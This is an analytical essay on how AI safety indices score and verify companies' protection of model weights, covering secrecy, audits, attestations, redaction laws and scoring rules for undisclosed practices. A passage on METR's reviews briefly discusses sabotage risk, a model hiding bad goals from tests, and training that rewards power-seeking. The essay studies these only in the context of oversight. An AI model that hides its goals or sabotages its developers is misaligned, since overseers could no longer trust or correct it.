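A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, so one theft can undo much of the developer's other safety work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and that a run could cost less than $50. Protecting the weights of such a model is one of the most important practices a safety index could score. Companies also have a stronger reason to keep the details of this protection secret than those of almost any other practice, because thieves could read anything disclosed to raters.

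### How the White House study scored security

Wang and colleagues split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats (staff who might steal or leak them), and limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two of the three, while Amazon and Google met one.

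The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% elsewhere. The difference is due to Palantir, which the researchers gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With those points, the average is 22.9% and ten companies have zero. The abstract instead counts Palantir as zero, which brings the number of companies with zero to 11. It would be cleaner to leave Palantir out, which would make the average 17.8%, with ten of the remaining 15 companies at zero.

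No other company got these points by default, not even those that largely didn't develop models. Scale AI, which was scored on a product for military and intelligence planning, got three zeros. So did Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, each of which had released the weights of the model it was scored on. Nobody needs to steal the weights of Llama 3.3, because anyone can download them. The promise covers proprietary and unreleased weights, so these companies may well have had other models to protect, but searching for how Meta secures Llama is a poor way to learn about those models.

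Several other zeros depended on wording. General good practice in cybersecurity and limits on access to code and data did not count. Cohere said that only authorised employees who need it for their role can access its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got a zero because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got the point for giving access only to necessary personnel for business purposes, although the published justification doesn't mention weights either. Anthropic missed that point, although it had disclosed that it was introducing controls that require two people to act together. Weights are files on a company's infrastructure, so protecting the infrastructure also gives the weights some protection.

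IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell security services to other companies, but the researchers found no clear statement that they use those services to protect their own models. It would be odd for IBM to sell insider-threat detection without running any itself, so its score of zero may be wrong. But even if IBM has such a programme, it may not cover the people who build its Granite models.

### Does one company's disclosure show that others could disclose?

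Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness about security could undermine it. But they say that at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that the others could make "Pareto improvements", changes that help someone and harm nobody. Here, the public would learn more and no company would become easier to steal from.

The reply is convincing for the kind of fact these indicators cover. Anthropic earned the point on insider threats because its safety policy indicates that it has an insider-risk programme. A thief planning to bribe an employee would already assume that such a programme exists, so it's hard to see how another company would endanger itself by saying that it has one too.

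The reply is weaker as a general argument. Apart from Palantir, which got the point by default, Anthropic is the only company that met the insider-threat indicator, and outsiders can't tell whether its disclosure did any harm. No company met all three indicators on the evidence, so nobody has shown that disclosing everything the researchers wanted is safe. The companies that disclosed their practices presumably chose to because they had something worth mentioning. A company with no insider-threat programme can't truthfully say what Anthropic said, so it must either say nothing or reveal a weakness to potential thieves by admitting that it has no programme.

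Saying nothing also becomes riskier as more companies disclose, because silence is then a better sign that a company has no security programme. Thieves can use a scorecard's zeros to find easier targets. That leaves at least one company worse off, so the change is no longer a Pareto improvement. The exposed company might respond by improving its security, which would be good, but it would be vulnerable in the meantime.

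The eight companies that earned the 2025 transparency index's point on protecting weights are better evidence for the reply. The published subtotals imply that they were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. They point out that Anthropic and Google did so, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

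Eight companies are much better evidence than one. IBM's point is especially interesting because Wang and colleagues had given it three zeros based on documents published by the end of 2024. IBM may have added protections within a few months, but it seems more likely that it already had them and had never written about them in connection with its models. Of the five companies without the point, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had openly released the weights of their main models, so they had less to protect.

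### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

This problem arose as soon as Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, appeared in 2024. A critic posting as "Dan H", evidently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, argued online that the security scores seemed reversed. Large technology companies have spent far longer than startups like Anthropic and OpenAI learning to protect valuable assets, such as the cloud services that other businesses depend on, and he thought this gave them a sizeable advantage.

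Stein-Perlman shared the impression but replied that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture the quality of a company's security, and that the site carried several warnings about this. Stein-Perlman then asked for criteria that would capture what Google does well. One participant mentioned that Google's staff log in with physical security keys, which not every company manages to do reliably, but was unsure what a good checklist would contain.

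Hendrycks estimates what large companies probably do before looking at any document about model weights. This is a sensible starting point, but experienced companies can still have serious security failures. In 2024 a US government review board concluded that Microsoft, despite its decades of experience, could have prevented a serious breach by hackers linked to China. A company can also protect its cloud customers well and still give too many of its own researchers access to model weights.

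Wang and colleagues' security scores follow much the same order that Hendrycks objected to. Anthropic and OpenAI have 67%, Google and Amazon have 33%, and Meta has zero. Microsoft, at 67%, is the exception. The similarity does little to defend AI Lab Watch, because both teams relied on what companies had published. If startups write more about protecting their weights, perhaps because investors and safety researchers ask them about it, they will score higher on both scorecards.

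Another participant argued that companies should get no credit for promises about security and should have to demonstrate that they are secure. For example, a company could set up a server that runs a model and let well-funded testers try to break in. The test would show how good part of the company's security is, even if the company had published little about it. It would not cover the researchers' laptops or the places where the company trains its next model.

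### Leaving security out of the index

The Future of Life Institute avoids these disputed scores by looking at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems, rather than how much they invest in protecting their weights. This is reasonable to score, but it is largely a different subject, because a company can test carefully whether its model could break into a bank's network and still leave the model's weights poorly guarded.

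Security also appears in the index's Safety Frameworks domain, where one of the four indicators covers three kinds of mitigation, including containment. If every part of the index had equal weight, containment would make up 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 of the overall grade, or about 1.4%. The reviewers choose their own weights, so the real share may differ. The domain covers what companies have written in their safety frameworks, which may not reflect how well they protect their model weights.

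The omission matters because the value of other safeguards depends on security. Suppose company A's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse its model and company B's stop 80%. A has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen within a year, and B has a 5% chance. If a thief can remove all the safeguards, the expected share of misuse attempts stopped at the end of the year is 63% for A (0.9 × 0.7) and 76% for B (0.8 × 0.95). An index that scores only the safeguards would rank A first, although B is safer.

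Because the index excludes security, a company also can't raise its score by improving its security or publishing more about it. Readers may not realise how much the grade leaves out. The institute explains the omission when it describes the index's limitations, but someone who sees only "C+" in a headline won't read that explanation.

### What a disclosure gives to a thief

Security specialists have argued for more than a century about when secrecy helps. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, which users can easily change, should have to be secret. By this principle, a company's defences are weak if they depend on nobody knowing their design.

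Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing everything is harmless. The principle is about ciphers, which mathematicians can study for years before anyone relies on them. A company's network contains thousands of programs and people, some with weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Knowing which version of a program the company uses can help a thief choose an attack. An employee who knows how much data someone must copy to set off an alarm can copy slightly less.

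Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) argues that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing the code of widely used software often does so, because many outsiders can find and fix its flaws, while attackers could have studied the finished program anyway. Publishing the route of a military convoy reduces security because it tells the enemy a lot and does not help the defenders.

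Swire also explains that secrecy is worth less when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first attacker, but it won't catch others who saw what happened. Anyone can attack a copy of commercial software at home thousands of times without being noticed. A company's internal network is harder to practise on, because each attempt may alert the defenders. A thief also needs to succeed only once, because the company can't recall copied weights. Secrecy about the details of weight security is therefore probably worth more than secrecy about the workings of ordinary software.

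Not all facts about security are details of this kind, however. They can be sorted by how much they would help a thief.

| Fact about security | Example | Help to a thief | Help to a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programme exists | The company tries to detect insider threats | Very little, because a competent thief would assume it | Enough for a yes-or-no indicator, but no guide to quality |
| The standard aimed at | The defences should stop organised criminals | Some, mainly in choosing a target | Allows comparisons, if the claims are true |
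| Results of outside tests | Hired testers failed to reach the weights | Little if the company has fixed the flaws, a lot if it hasn't | The best evidence of quality |
| System details | Software versions, network layout, what sets off an alarm | A lot | Little, because few raters could judge them |

The details in the last row are the most dangerous to publish and among the least useful to raters, who can learn most of what matters without them. The boundaries between rows are not sharp. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that it built a service called AccessManager to control access to sensitive resources, including model weights. This is a detail about its systems, but the name and purpose of an internal tool are unlikely to help a thief much. However, facts that are harmless separately can be useful to a thief when combined.

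### Company claims on RAND's scale

The second row of the table requires a common scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, provides one with five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
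| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company can state its security level without publishing its network layout. In the summer of 2025, four companies made claims that outsiders could try to place on this scale. The companies have since revised their safety frameworks, so the claims may be out of date, but they are good examples of what a rater can and can't learn from such statements.

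Google DeepMind said that it had put RAND's level 2 security in place. Anthropic said that it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, which sounds like level 3. However, its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process its model weights. RAND's level 3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic's claim fell short of it in this respect. Stein-Perlman argued that the gap was wider than it looked, because an outsider can break into an employee's account and use that employee's access.

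xAI said that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state. Taken literally, this also suggests about level 3. OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but did not specify which attackers it could stop, so outsiders could not place it. Stein-Perlman guessed that it was slightly above level 2, found Google DeepMind's claim entirely credible and considered xAI's very implausible. These are one observer's judgements, and neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had published evidence to support its claim.

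A rater who credited each company with the security level it claimed would have scored xAI above Google DeepMind. This is a worse version of the problem Hendrycks raised about AI Lab Watch, because the company with the most modest claim may have had better security. A claimed security level is much stronger evidence when someone outside the company has tested it.

The statements were still useful because critics could examine them. Critics could see that Anthropic's standard excluded some insiders only because the company had published it in enough detail. OpenAI's vaguer sentence gave them much less to examine. Stein-Perlman could also compare the claims with the security that seemed necessary, which was level 3 for models that might help extremists make biological weapons. Google DeepMind's claim was credible, but the security it described was inadequate by that measure. A rater who gives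 a point to any company that discloses its security level would give Google DeepMind full marks for it, which is right for a transparency index but wrong for a safety index.

### Telling security reasons from other reasons

Companies can cite security when they are really protecting trade secrets or avoiding embarrassment. Raters can check whether security plausibly explains why a company is withholding a particular piece of information. It is an obvious reason not to disclose what sets off the company's alarms, but a much weaker reason not to say whether the company has an insider-threat programme at all, since a thief could do little with that information.

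Raters can also compare companies that face similar threats of theft. If eight developers describe how they protect their model weights and a ninth says any description would be too dangerous, the ninth should have to explain how its position differs. It may have a good answer, such as a recent attack or a contract with a military customer. Raters can check the company's sales material as well, since businesses that sell cloud services often describe their security at length to win contracts. Withholding a fact from a rater does not protect the company if it already shares that fact with customers.

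A security reason for secrecy often no longer applies once the company fixes the flaw or retires the system, but the flaw can stay embarrassing for years. If a company keeps only its current arrangements secret and later publishes what testers found and how it responded, its behavior is consistent with a real concern for security.

Raters would be unwise to give a company credit just for saying that disclosure would create a security risk. Wan and colleagues accept contracts as a reason for withholding information, but another party can confirm that a contract exists. A security risk is a prediction about what unknown people might do with the information, and any company could make that prediction about almost anything it would rather not publish.

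These checks are least useful for the companies with the worst security. If a competent criminal could steal a company's weights in a week, the company has a real security reason to hide this, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment, because publishing it would probably lead to a theft. A company at level 4 would help thieves much less by stating its level, because few of them could act on the information. A good reason for secrecy is therefore not evidence that the secret practice is good, and giving credit for the reason would reward some of the companies that guard their weights worst.

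A company that has strong security but keeps the details secret for fear of helping thieves should still be willing to let a trusted outsider inspect its defences in confidence. If it refuses this too, that fear is a much weaker explanation for its secrecy.

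## Credit for practices checked in confidence

A confidential inspection helps a rater only if the inspector reports on it publicly. In an *attestation*, an outside party states that it has checked a practice whose details stay confidential. The company shows the inspector its evidence, the inspector publishes what it checked and concluded, and the rater scores that statement without seeing the evidence.

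Investors already rely on company accounts that auditors have checked in confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers. They argue that publication alone can't justify trust in leading AI companies, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Two of the paper's authors, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, have worked on scorecards that use the zero-credit rule, though according to the paper, not every author endorses every claim.

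Giving credit for attestations can also draw information from companies that would take a zero rather than disclose a practice publicly. In the earlier model, a company that valued a point at 10 but would lose 12 by disclosing accepted the zero. If it could earn the same point through an attestation and lose only 4, it would come out 6 ahead.

### What the statement has to contain

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that publishes nothing, hires a firm to review its safety programme, and the firm declares it "robust". The firm may have spent a year studying the test logs or only an afternoon interviewing the head of communications, so a rater can't use this verdict alone.

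A better statement would say that in March 2026 the firm examined the biological-risk tests that Larkfield ran on one named model before release. Larkfield gave the firm all the logs. The firm chose 20 of the 60 tests to rerun and got matching results on 18. It also found that Larkfield had followed its own written testing policy. Larkfield paid a fixed fee in advance and could remove trade secrets from the report, but could not change or block the conclusion.

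The rater can now give credit for biological testing of that model, but not for testing against cyberattacks or for tests of next year's model. The standard matters as much as the scope, because a company's compliance with its own policy is a good sign only if the policy is demanding. The firm should therefore either describe the policy or also measure the tests against an outside standard.

Dates can matter even within a month. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed two versions of the same Anthropic risk report, dated February 11 and March 3, and published a separate review of each. It promised a further update if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse when those assumptions fail.

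A published pass is weaker evidence when a fail could have been withheld, which is easy to overlook because the pass reads the same either way. Suppose 60% of companies have a practice, and an auditor passes 95% of those that have it and 10% of those that don't. If every result is published, a company that passes has the practice with probability 0.93. Now suppose companies can hire up to three such auditors in turn and publish only a pass. If the auditors' errors are independent, a company without the practice has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass, and the probability that a company with a published pass has the practice drops to 0.85.

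Companies vary in how much control they keep over what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was cut, including details of an "assurance checklist" and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected METR's conclusions or tone. For a 2026 study of four companies, METR let each company approve which non-public evidence appeared but gave none of them editorial control. The second arrangement is safer for a rater, although a company could still keep embarrassing evidence out of the public report.

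### Security certificates

Many firms that sell software to businesses already have outside auditors assess their security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between.

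Both apply only to the systems that the company puts in scope. An AI company could get a clean SOC 2 report on the service its customers use while the servers that hold its unreleased models go unexamined. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a common way for audits to mislead. A rater would need to check that the description of what the auditor examined includes model weights. That is often impossible with SOC 2, because companies usually show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

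A certificate also doesn't show which attackers on RAND's scale a company could stop. Under ISO 27001, a company assesses its own risks and decides which of the listed controls it needs, giving reasons for any it leaves out. A company that plans for ordinary criminals can therefore pass without being able to stop a state's cyber agency. Neither scheme covers tests for dangerous capabilities. A certificate is reasonable evidence of orderly security management, but Wang and colleagues would not have counted that towards protecting model weights.

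### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits designed around AI companies. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can establish | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mainly one system, through its programming interface, with a few internal documents and interviews | No glaring problems in that system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Already |
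| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth, internal safety documents, records of decisions, staff in many roles | Whether a sample of the company's own tests took place as described | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, training data, any decision or process | Subtle errors across the company, and some deception | Possibly early 2027 |
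| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That the company is not hiding anything important | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its authors include staff of organisations whose main work is testing AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, but they openly acknowledge that existing practice is weak, noting that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

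A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how good the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, and a rater who gave points for the level alone would reward that company for being thoroughly examined. The score therefore has to depend on the finding, and the rater can use the level to judge how far to believe it.

Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but will probably miss fraud. This weakness is tolerable for most practices, because a company that shows outsiders fake logs risks far more than one that exaggerates on its website.

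### A published review of a redacted report

The most detailed public examples come from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model will act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed, and METR reads the full text. In its review of the first report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

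METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered how much was redacted, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of its disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm to itself.

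METR also shows readers how private evidence changed its judgement. It had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from its automated scan of the tasks, which readers can't repeat, and METR downgraded the concern to minor. METR told the public that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic had done a basic check of those by hand.

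In its review, METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four main claims. It was uncertain about one of the three, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also objected that the main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A rater would do better to score each claim separately, because recording only "METR agreed" would leave out most of these findings.

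One limit is that METR assessed the report's redactions but not its omissions. Anthropic had privately told METR things that do not appear in the report, and METR did not assess whether each one should have been included. A company can therefore hide information without a visible redaction by leaving it out of the report from the start.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this kind of access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It includes a short statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement places almost no burden on a company and addresses readers' most obvious worry about the missing text.

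### What the law lets companies withhold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the transparency law that xAI cites in its framework, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a safety framework and, with each new advanced model, summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If they do, they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

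The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost exactly the same redaction rule. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require the framework to cover how the company secures unreleased model weights, so a large developer can't lawfully omit that subject. But the developer can cover it in two vague sentences, which leaves nothing to redact and keeps the detailed procedures in internal documents to which the rule doesn't apply.

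Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and unlike California's law, the Code does not require them to explain each redaction.

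US state regulators also receive material that the public doesn't, such as companies' regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. None of these filings is an attestation. A rater knows only that the company had to send the document, and the regulator may have found it alarming or not read it at all.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that earlier drafts of New York's law included an audit requirement,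 which was later dropped.

The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, though the company may require auditors to read material on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report has to describe the method, the kind of information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and an appropriately redacted copy. A company therefore can't hide an unfavorable audit, which solves the problem of the three auditors.

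The audit still has two weaknesses for a rater. It covers whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including whether it follows its own framework, but the act sets no minimum level of security or testing, so a company with modest promises can pass easily. The redaction rule also applies to the audit report, so a company could probably cite cybersecurity to black out the details of a finding that its weights are badly protected.

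Some companies should have outside auditors sooner. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. On January 1, 2027, a rater could at most record which companies had hired an auditor, and would have to wait for a published finding before giving credit for the practices themselves.

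### Scoring a redaction

A redaction that the company marks and explains is better evidence than silence, but how much better depends on who has read the hidden text. This applies, for example, to an indicator of whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats.

| What the rater finds | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | Only what silence usually shows |
| A blacked-out passage under the heading "Insider threats" | The company has written something about the subject |
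| A note that the passage describes the company's programme and is hidden for cybersecurity | The company claims to have a programme and may break the law if the claim is false |
| The same note, and an outside reader who calls the redaction reasonable | The label is probably accurate, but the programme could still be poor |
| An outside reader's finding on the programme itself | The programme exists, and is as good as the reader found it to be |

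The second row is weaker than it looks, because a company can redact an admission that it lacks a practice as easily as a description of one it has. For example, it would have good security reasons to remove the sentence "We have not yet set up a programme." The duty to describe a redaction's character helps, since a company that described that sentence as an account of its programme would be misleading the public. In California and New York, a materially misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk is unlawful unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

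A strict zero-credit rule gives each of the first four rows a zero on a safety index. That is hard to defend for the third and fourth rows, where the company has made a specific claim and an outsider may have read the text behind it.

### Who pays, and who can afford it

An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed, because it wants to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A nonprofit reviewer that takes no money from the company still has some of the same incentive, because it needs the company's permission to come back unless the law gives it access.

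That permission can lapse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. METR's favourable comments on earlier reports should not count towards the score for that one.

Reviews also tend to be narrower than readers assume. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers, as its title indicates, one section of one report. Even the fuller reviews concern what the models might do, so a rater can't use them to give credit for protecting model weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute already has an indicator for independent review of safety evaluations, but a company with a narrow review and one with a broad review could both cite them under it, and the people scoring the companies have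 to notice the difference.

A small company with good practices may go without credit because an audit would cost it more than the credit is worth. A large company can more easily afford a similar bill, so credit for attestations could give large companies an advantage that they mostly lack in the transparency index. A cheaper check of one or two practices, which several small companies could commission from the same auditor, would reduce that advantage.

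Finally, readers have to trust a judgement they can't repeat. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Until one exists, raters can best judge an auditor by whether it has ever published a finding its client disliked and whether its past conclusions held up when more information came out.

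## Partial credit, score ranges and "unknown"

A rater who finds neither published evidence nor an attestation of a practice can enter a number other than zero, leave the indicator out of the company's score, or show readers the gap. These rules rest on different assumptions about silent companies, and companies can exploit each of them.

### Other numbers for a blank

The simplest alternative is to give every blank the same fraction of a point, q. Take a practice that a company either has or lacks, and let r be the probability that a silent company has it. The average squared error of the score is then

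r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term is the same whatever the rater enters, so the most accurate entry is r, and half a point is more accurate than zero whenever r is above 0.25. In the earlier examples, r was 0.13 when 90% of the companies with a practice disclosed it, so zero is the better entry. When only 20% disclosed it, r was 0.55, so half a point is better. For a practice that 60% of companies have, zero is more accurate than half a point only if more than about 78% of those companies disclose it.

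Half credit for undisclosed practices is easy to exploit, however. Suppose a scorecard has ten equally weighted indicators. A company that documents four practices and admits it lacks the other six scores 0.4. A company that publishes nothing scores 0.5, even if it has none of the practices. The honest company could raise its own score to 0.7 by deleting its admissions.

A rater could instead enter an estimate of r for each practice. If the estimates are good, no other single number is more accurate on average. But raters don't know how common a practice is or how often companies disclose it, so the estimates would be partly guesses. They would also be awkward to defend for individual companies. A rater who shared Dan Hendrycks's view of large technology companies would give Google more credit than a startup for undisclosed security, and Google would keep that credit even if its security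 had got worse.

This rule also gives companies the least reason to disclose practices that raters already think are common. In the earlier example where disclosure costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, half of the companies with the practice disclose it under the zero-credit rule. If silent companies instead get credit in proportion to the estimated probability that they have the practice, and raters keep updating that estimate, the share that discloses settles at about 23%.

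A rater who fills a blank with the average score of the company's peers avoids guessing about each practice, but has to decide whose scores to average. On the White House indicator for insider threats, only Anthropic earned the point on evidence. The peer average there is about 0.07 (leaving out Palantir) if silent companies count as zeros, and 1 if the rater averages only the companies with evidence.

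The second version can also reverse the unravelling described earlier. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have practices worth 80, 50 and 20 points, and all three disclose them. Cedar can raise its score from 20 to 65, the average of the other two scores, by withholding its practices. Alder is then Birch's only disclosing peer, so Birch's score rises to 80 if it also stops disclosing. All three companies then score 80, although only Alder discloses its practices.

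When a company stops disclosing something, a rater could carry its last answer forward. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The old figure is a poor guide to a newer model. A whistleblowing policy changes less from year to year, so last year's answer is a more reasonable guess, although a company that abandoned its policy could keep the point by not disclosing the change.

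### Leaving the indicator out

A rater can also drop blank indicators and divide the company's points by the total weight of the rest. This has the same effect as giving the company its own average on every blank. If ten practices are weighted equally, a company that fully documents three and says nothing about the others scores 3 out of 3, so it can get a perfect score by publishing only its strengths.

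Questions that don't apply to a company are the exception, because leaving them out of the score hides nothing about it. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* explains the scoring for the index Kogen studied, which covers what technology and telecommunications companies disclose about users' rights. The index excludes "not applicable" answers from scores and averages, so they count neither for nor against a company.

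Palantir's score on the White House promises depends on how its three indicators for weight security are treated. Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 46.7% with one default point for each indicator and 36.7% with zeros. Dropping the three indicators gives 11 out of 27, or 40.7%.

### Showing the gap

A score range makes no guess about silent companies. Its low end gives every blank a zero and its high end gives every blank full marks. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to missing data, and statisticians often call the two ends *Manski bounds*. In the notation used earlier, with the sums running over different sets of indicators,

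low = Σ wᵢxᵢ (indicators with evidence)

high = low + Σ wᵢ (indicators without evidence)

The width of the range is therefore one minus the coverage, if the rater counts each indicator by its weight. Of the two companies that scored 0.3 under the zero-credit rule, the one that documented three practices out of ten and disclosed nothing about the other seven now has a range of 0.3 to 1. The one that admitted lacking seven still has a score of exactly 0.3.

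Publishing evidence of a practice raises the low end of a company's range, so companies still have a reason to disclose what they do. But admitting that a practice is absent lowers the high end below 100% without raising the low end, which gives them a reason not to disclose gaps.

Another option is to mark each undisclosed practice "unknown" and print coverage, the share of indicators with known answers, beside the overall score. A company that admits it lacks a practice then raises its coverage, so it gains something by being honest. But the rater still has to decide how unknowns affect the overall score. Counting only the known indicators amounts to dropping the others, and counting unknowns as zero gives them the same score as absent practices under a different label.

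Ranking Digital Rights distinguished missing disclosure from inadequate disclosure in its answers but not in its scores. For each element of an indicator, its researchers chose between "yes", "partial", "no", "no disclosure found" and "not applicable". They recorded "no" when a company had published something on the subject that lacked the required information, and "no disclosure found" when they could find no answer on the company's website. Both scored zero, so readers can tell them apart only by looking up the individual answers.

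Ranking Digital Rights dealt with legal obstacles in a similar way. It didn't adjust a company's score if national law made disclosure harder, but it published an analysis of how the law might have affected the result. This keeps the score simple while still giving interested readers the explanation. The same document describes the index as evaluating companies "on what they do or don't do", which overstates what an index of disclosure can measure.

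A rater can withhold an overall score when it has evidence on too few indicators, for example fewer than eight out of twelve. This prevents a grade from being based on very little evidence. But it also lets a company that expects an F avoid it by publishing less, much as Apple and Microsoft got no score in the 2025 transparency index after declining to take part.

### The White House scores under other rules

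Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores and note that others could use the data to build different scoring schemes. The following table does this for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. It changes only the three indicators on protecting model weights, not the other 27.

| Company | As published | Three indicators dropped for everyone | Half credit for each blank | Score range |
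|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25/30 (83.3%) | 23/27 (85.2%) | 85.0% | 83.3–86.7% |
| Anthropic | 24/30 (80.0%) | 22/27 (81.5%) | 81.7% | 80.0–83.3% |
| Google | 23/30 (76.7%) | 22/27 (81.5%) | 80.0% | 76.7–83.3% |
| Microsoft | 22/30 (73.3%) | 20/27 (74.1%) | 75.0% | 73.3–76.7% |
| Meta | 20/30 (66.7%) | 20/27 (74.1%) | 71.7% | 66.7–76.7% |
| Amazon | 20/30 (66.7%) | 19/27 (70.4%) | 70.0% | 66.7–73.3% |

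Dropping the three indicators brings Google level with Anthropic and Meta level with Microsoft, because Anthropic and Microsoft had each earned two of the deleted points with published evidence. Meta had earned none, so it loses nothing. Dropping the indicators has the same effect as giving Meta 0.74 of a point on each, or about 2.2 in all, which is more than the one point that Google and Amazon each earned by publishing documents.

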